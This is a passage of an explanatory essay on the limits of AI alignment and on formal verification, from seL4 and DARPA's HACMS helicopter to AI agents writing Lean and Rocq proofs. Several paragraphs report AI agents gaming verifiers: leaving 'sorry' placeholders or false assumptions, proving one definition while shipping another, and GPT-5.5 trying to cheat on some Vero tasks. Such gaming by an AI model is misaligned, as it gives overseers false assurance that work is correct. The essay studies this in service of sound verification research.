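A different kind of theorem concerns how much communication it takes to agree on what an AI should do. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) considers *N* agents, some human and some artificial, and *M* objectives, such as honesty or privacy. Each objective gives every possible situation a score between 0 and 1. The agents begin with different beliefs and exchange messages until, on every objective, their expected scores are very likely to be within some margin ε of each other.

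Nayebi makes this as easy as possible by assuming that the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Even so, for some objectives and starting beliefs, every possible method needs at least roughly

*M* × *N*² × log(1/ε) bits.

Doubling the number of objectives doubles the communication required, and having ten times as many agents multiplies it by a hundred. Greater precision requires little extra communication, because halving the margin adds only a fixed amount for each objective and pair of agents.

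Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable. The formula supports this only if the number of objectives is enormous. With 100 objectives, 1,000 agents and a margin of 0.01, it gives about 660 million bits, ignoring a constant factor. That is about 83 megabytes, less than many people send in a day. The total would be unmanageable if every situation needed its own objective, because 50 yes-or-no facts can combine into about 10¹⁵ situations.

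Nayebi proves a higher minimum for one natural family of methods, in which each bit of a message can change beliefs only by a limited factor. This minimum also grows with the number of possible situations, even if there are few objectives, unless the agents' beliefs start out very close. Nayebi (2025), an earlier version of the paper, found exponential slowdowns for agents with limited computing power.

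Nayebi also gives a procedure that always reaches agreement, mainly to show that agreement is possible. For ten agents and five objectives, with a margin of 0.1 and a 10% chance of failure, its formula allows for more than 12 trillion messages, while the general minimum is about 1,700 bits, so much better procedures may exist.

These are worst cases, like the programs in Turing's argument. They show that some sets of values take a great deal of effort to agree on, but not that human values are among them. Nayebi recommends agreeing on a short list of values and concentrating on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous. That would reduce the effort, but the parties could still agree and be wrong, as when a driver and a self-driving car both treat an icy road as dry.

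## Have AI systems that write proofs made verification affordable?

Engineers can prove that a particular program is safe despite Turing's theorem, but for decades such proofs usually took too much work. The best-known measure of that effort comes from the 2009 proof of seL4, an operating system kernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a mistake in it can undermine every other program on the machine.

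### Twenty person-years for one kernel

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the kernel at three levels. An abstract specification states what each request to the kernel does, an executable design adds the data structures and algorithms, and 8,700 lines of C make it run fast. Klein and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that the C code does only what the design allows, and that the design does only what the specification allows. The kernel therefore never crashes or enters an infinite loop, and no program can take it over by sending malformed requests.

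Most of the work went into invariants. For example, in some of the kernel's lists, each item has a pointer to the next and the next has a pointer back, and the two must always agree. Other parts of the kernel might accidentally overwrite one of these pointers, so the researchers had to show that none does. They proved more than 150 invariants, many of which depended on one another.

The seL4 proof came to 200,000 lines. The work took about 20 person-years, 9 of them on general tools and 11 on seL4 itself, whereas designing and programming the kernel took 2.2. Ordinary use and an attempt to move the kernel to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code. Verification then exposed 144. Many of these were typing mistakes, but some could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

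Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler and the hardware were correct, along with 600 lines of assembly code and the 1,200 lines that start the machine. They also conceded that, as a cynic might say, a proof like theirs only shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They replied that the specification is easier to reason about because it is a third as long as the C code and uses simpler concepts.

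### A helicopter with hackers on board

Few organisations can spend 20 person-years on 8,700 lines of code, and a helicopter contains far more than that. The HACMS programme at DARPA, the American military research agency, therefore used a small amount of verified software to protect a large amount of unverified software. Its main test vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013 professional hackers gained enough control of the helicopter to crash it or send it anywhere they liked.

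*Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by engineers from the programme, describes the repair. They used seL4 to divide the mission computer into compartments that can communicate only through fixed channels. The camera software ran in its own compartment on ordinary Linux, which they expected to have security holes. In a simplified version of the design, only one component can reach the flight computer, and it forwards only authenticated commands. Boeing's engineers did most of the rebuilding.

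According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the hackers then had six weeks to break in again and failed. The programme next gave them full control of the camera's compartment, but even with all the code and documentation, they could not get out of it. They tried again while the helicopter was in the air with people on board, and the pilots noticed no difference in how it flew.

The test supports the isolation proof, but much of the software had no proof that it behaved correctly. Engineers wrote some of it in Ivory, a programming language that prevents many kinds of crash but doesn't guarantee correct behaviour. They also argued only informally that isolating the parts made the whole helicopter secure. A hijacked camera could still send false data through its permitted channel. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) adds that the guarantee for the HACMS autopilot's incoming commands protected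 it only against malformed messages, not against harmful commands in the correct format.

### Why the author of a proof need not be trustworthy

Language models can now do much of the work that took Klein's group years. Suppose a program adds the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, one at a time, and its specification is that the result equals *n*(*n* + 1)/2. No computer can test every *n*, so the proof needs an invariant.

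A model might first propose "the total is never negative". This is true, but the specification does not follow from it, so the verifier rejects the proof with an error message. The model reads the message and proposes "after *k* steps, the total is *k*(*k* + 1)/2". Both sides are 0 at the start. If the rule holds after *k* steps, the next step adds *k* + 1, and

*k*(*k* + 1)/2 + (*k* + 1) = (*k* + 1)(*k* + 2)/2,

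so the rule still holds. After *n* steps it gives the specification, and the verifier accepts the proof.

As with proof-carrying code, nobody has to trust the author. Kang and Kim point out that the verifier accepts or rejects each candidate regardless of the method that produced it, so a bad guess wastes only computing time. Reviewing an AI's code by reading it gives less protection, because incorrect code can look right.

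The loop needs a filter against cheating. Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", that lets a programmer leave a proof unfinished, and Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, lets a programmer assume a falsehood, from which anything follows. These are useful in unfinished work, but a model can leave them in to pass the check. Lean also lets a programmer give a function one definition for proofs and another for the computer to run. An agent could prove theorems about the first and deliver a program that runs the second.

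### Olympiad problems and 700 manuscripts

The loop first attracted attention in mathematics, where the theorem itself is the specification. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Nature* in 2025, learned by trial and error, with Lean checking its attempts. Together with a companion program for geometry, it solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated them into formal language. A year later, Seed-Prover and Seed-Geometry solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad.

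OpenAI's release in October 2026 was much larger. Kang and Kim report that an unreleased model had been given about 4,000 problems, and that the press counted 722 manuscripts at the release. By 9 October, OpenAI put the number at 719. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean files could have issues.

A mathematician checking a manuscript without a Lean file still has to read the whole argument. With a Lean file, the mathematician can skip the proof and read only the theorem and its definitions to see whether they express the manuscript's claim. This saves a lot of work, but someone still has to do that reading. OpenAI's catalogue of formal results includes a theorem about where the Riemann zeta function can equal zero, but when Kang and Kim looked, the catalogue listed its own review status as unchecked.

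### From single functions to whole programs

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested the same loop on software. "Vericoding" means giving a model a formal specification and having it write both the program and the proof. They collected 12,504 specifications, mostly for single functions, and usually allowed a model five attempts at each. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. On an easier task, proving existing Dafny programs correct, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

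The gap between languages is probably partly due to Dafny and Verus passing routine steps to an automatic solver, while a Lean proof has to spell out more of them. But the tasks also differed. *AlgoVeri* removed that difference by using the same 77 classical algorithms in all three languages. Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3% of them in Dafny, about half the rate in the vericoding test, so neither percentage measures how much software AI can verify in general.

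A large program is harder to verify than a collection of small ones because its parts depend on one another. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 43 software projects, with a total of 2,705 specifications, and 90 minutes for each project. The agents had to write the missing code in Lean and prove every specification. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its highest setting completed 27 projects, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8. On ten projects, every agent failed, even when the researchers supplied the code and asked only for proofs.

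GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications, and its failures came in clusters. If they had been scattered at random, it would almost never have completed a project with 63 specifications, the average. The clusters formed because groups of specifications depended on the same few invariants, and an agent that never found those invariants could prove none of the group. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026), which covers more than thirty algorithms, found a related problem, in which parts that pass the verifier separately can fail when it checks the whole program.

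Language models have quickly become better at writing proofs. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reported that language models could not prove a typical theorem from the seL4 project, even after several rounds of error messages. By July, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* reported that Claude Code, an ordinary programming assistant, did better than systems designed specifically to write Coq proofs.

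### A second kernel in 102 days

The strongest evidence so far comes from *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026). The two MIT researchers used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel used to teach operating systems. The agents' proofs exposed 11 bugs in the kernel, some of which could crash it.

| | seL4 (2009) | xv6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
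| Kernel code | 8,700 lines of C, 600 of assembly | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | About 1.6 million lines |
| Work on the proof and its tools | About 20 person-years | 102 days |
| Compiler | Assumed correct | Not relied on, because the proof covers the compiled program |
| Code that starts the machine | Assumed correct | Proved |
| Several processors running at once | Not covered | Covered |
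| Every request to the kernel finishes | Proved | Not proved |
| One program cannot read another's data without permission | Proved later | Not proved |

If Kaashoek and Zeldovich had both worked on all 102 days, they would have spent a little over half a person-year. Comparing that with the 20 person-years for seL4 overstates the labor that the agents saved, because Kaashoek and Zeldovich could build on a mature proof assistant, an established logic for programs that run in parallel and an official mathematical model of the processor. Klein and colleagues had expected the proof for a second kernel to take 6 person-years with the tools they had built. Compared with that estimate, the saving in labor is about tenfold, excluding the cost of the agents' computing.

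The seL4 team designed their kernel to be easy to verify and kept interrupts switched off most of the time. xv6 was not designed for verification, and its proof has to cover every order in which several processors and devices might act. These differences make xv6 harder to verify, but the seL4 proof establishes some things that the newer xv6 proof leaves out.

One of Kaashoek and Zeldovich's theorems is that when a user types "echo hello world", xv6 can output only "hello world" or one of a list of error messages. The proof had to cover the kernel, the file system and the programs that read and carry out the command. A computer that never printed anything would also satisfy the theorem, so they ran xv6 to confirm that it does produce output.

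They did not read the 1.6 million lines, since Rocq had checked them. But they planned the project in detail, helped design the intermediate specifications, and gave the agents instructions about three times as long as their paper. Both had worked on a verified file system years earlier. A team without that experience might take much longer, or might not know what to ask for.

### Faults that a cheap proof can hide

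Now that AI agents can write proofs, a larger share of the remaining mistakes will be in the specifications people give them. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of their translated specifications by hand and found a handful that a trivial program could satisfy. Some had lost a condition in translation, while others had never captured the original description.

Ye and colleagues let agents report faulty specifications by proving that no program could meet them. This exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. The method cannot expose a specification that is too weak, because many programs can meet it. To find that kind of fault, somebody has to test the specification against wrong outputs, as in the sorting example.

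A specification can also omit a requirement that everyone took for granted. In five of Ye and colleagues' trials, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to prove correct. The new programs met all 250 specifications, whereas the agents could prove only 201 of them for the original algorithms. But the new programs were less efficient, and the specifications did not cover efficiency. A slower sorting routine might be acceptable, but a car that takes too long to calculate the right moment to brake will still crash.

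Errors in the checker matter more when the proof's author is an AI that searches for anything the checker will accept. A mathematician might use Lean for years without meeting the bugs that OpenAI's agents found by searching for them. Kang and Kim note that OpenAI prepared the October catalogue with a version of Lean released after the repairs. They suggest checking important proofs again with an independent program, or keeping the checker small enough for people to inspect. Agents also try to cheat outside deliberate tests. Of the specifications that GPT-5.5 failed to prove in Vero, graders rejected its work on 14% because it had tried to cheat.

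Kaashoek and Zeldovich also found a bug in the official RISC-V processor model that their proof relies on. If they had missed it, their theorem would have described a slightly different machine from the one people build.

Verified software also has to be verified again when it changes. When the seL4 team added a request that combined several existing ones, the code took a day to write and re-verification took less than a week. Adding interrupts and a new way of organising memory took several months, and re-verification took another one and a half to two person-years, about a third of the effort the team had previously spent on verification. The new features needed many new invariants, which every operation in the kernel had to preserve.

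Agents may reduce this cost too. *KVerus* (2026) describes a system that writes proofs for Rust projects as they change. Verus checks each proof, and people review it before it goes into the project. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have already moved their whole proof from Rocq to Lean, which would once have been a major project, but the kernel did not change during the move. In Vero, agents that rewrote part of a project often broke proofs in other parts. Most settled on a program early and kept struggling with the proofs when a different design might have made them easier.

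### Verified code and the AI that wrote it

A proof that an AI's program sorts numbers correctly covers only that program, not the next thing the AI writes or what the AI does when no verifier is checking. A dishonest model could write a correct sorting routine just because an incorrect one would fail verification.

A user can run an unverified program in a sandbox, and the xv6 theorem guarantees that the program will not damage the kernel or change any files except those it already has access to. But the theorem allows the program to print anything until the machine restarts. If the program were a language model, the theorem would allow it to print lies, bad medical advice and instructions for making weapons.

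Confinement is still worth having, and some of the sceptics of the 2000s would have recognised it as an engineering project. When Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, nobody had fully verified a general-purpose kernel. In 2009 it was possible but would have taken most of a small charity's staff years. By 2026 two experts could do it in little more than three months. AI companies can no longer say that there are no tools for verifying the software around their models, although they may have trouble hiring people who can use them. ARIA has committed £18 million in the hope that AI agents will make such tools practical for more people.

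AI systems that write proofs help much less with verifying an AI itself. Yudkowsky wanted a proof that an AI's goals would survive each change to its code. If those goals were a readable part of an ordinary program, a proof-writing system could now attempt that proof, and a proof checker could reject it if it was wrong. Current language models have no such part, so when one is retrained, nobody has a statement of its old goals to compare with the new ones.
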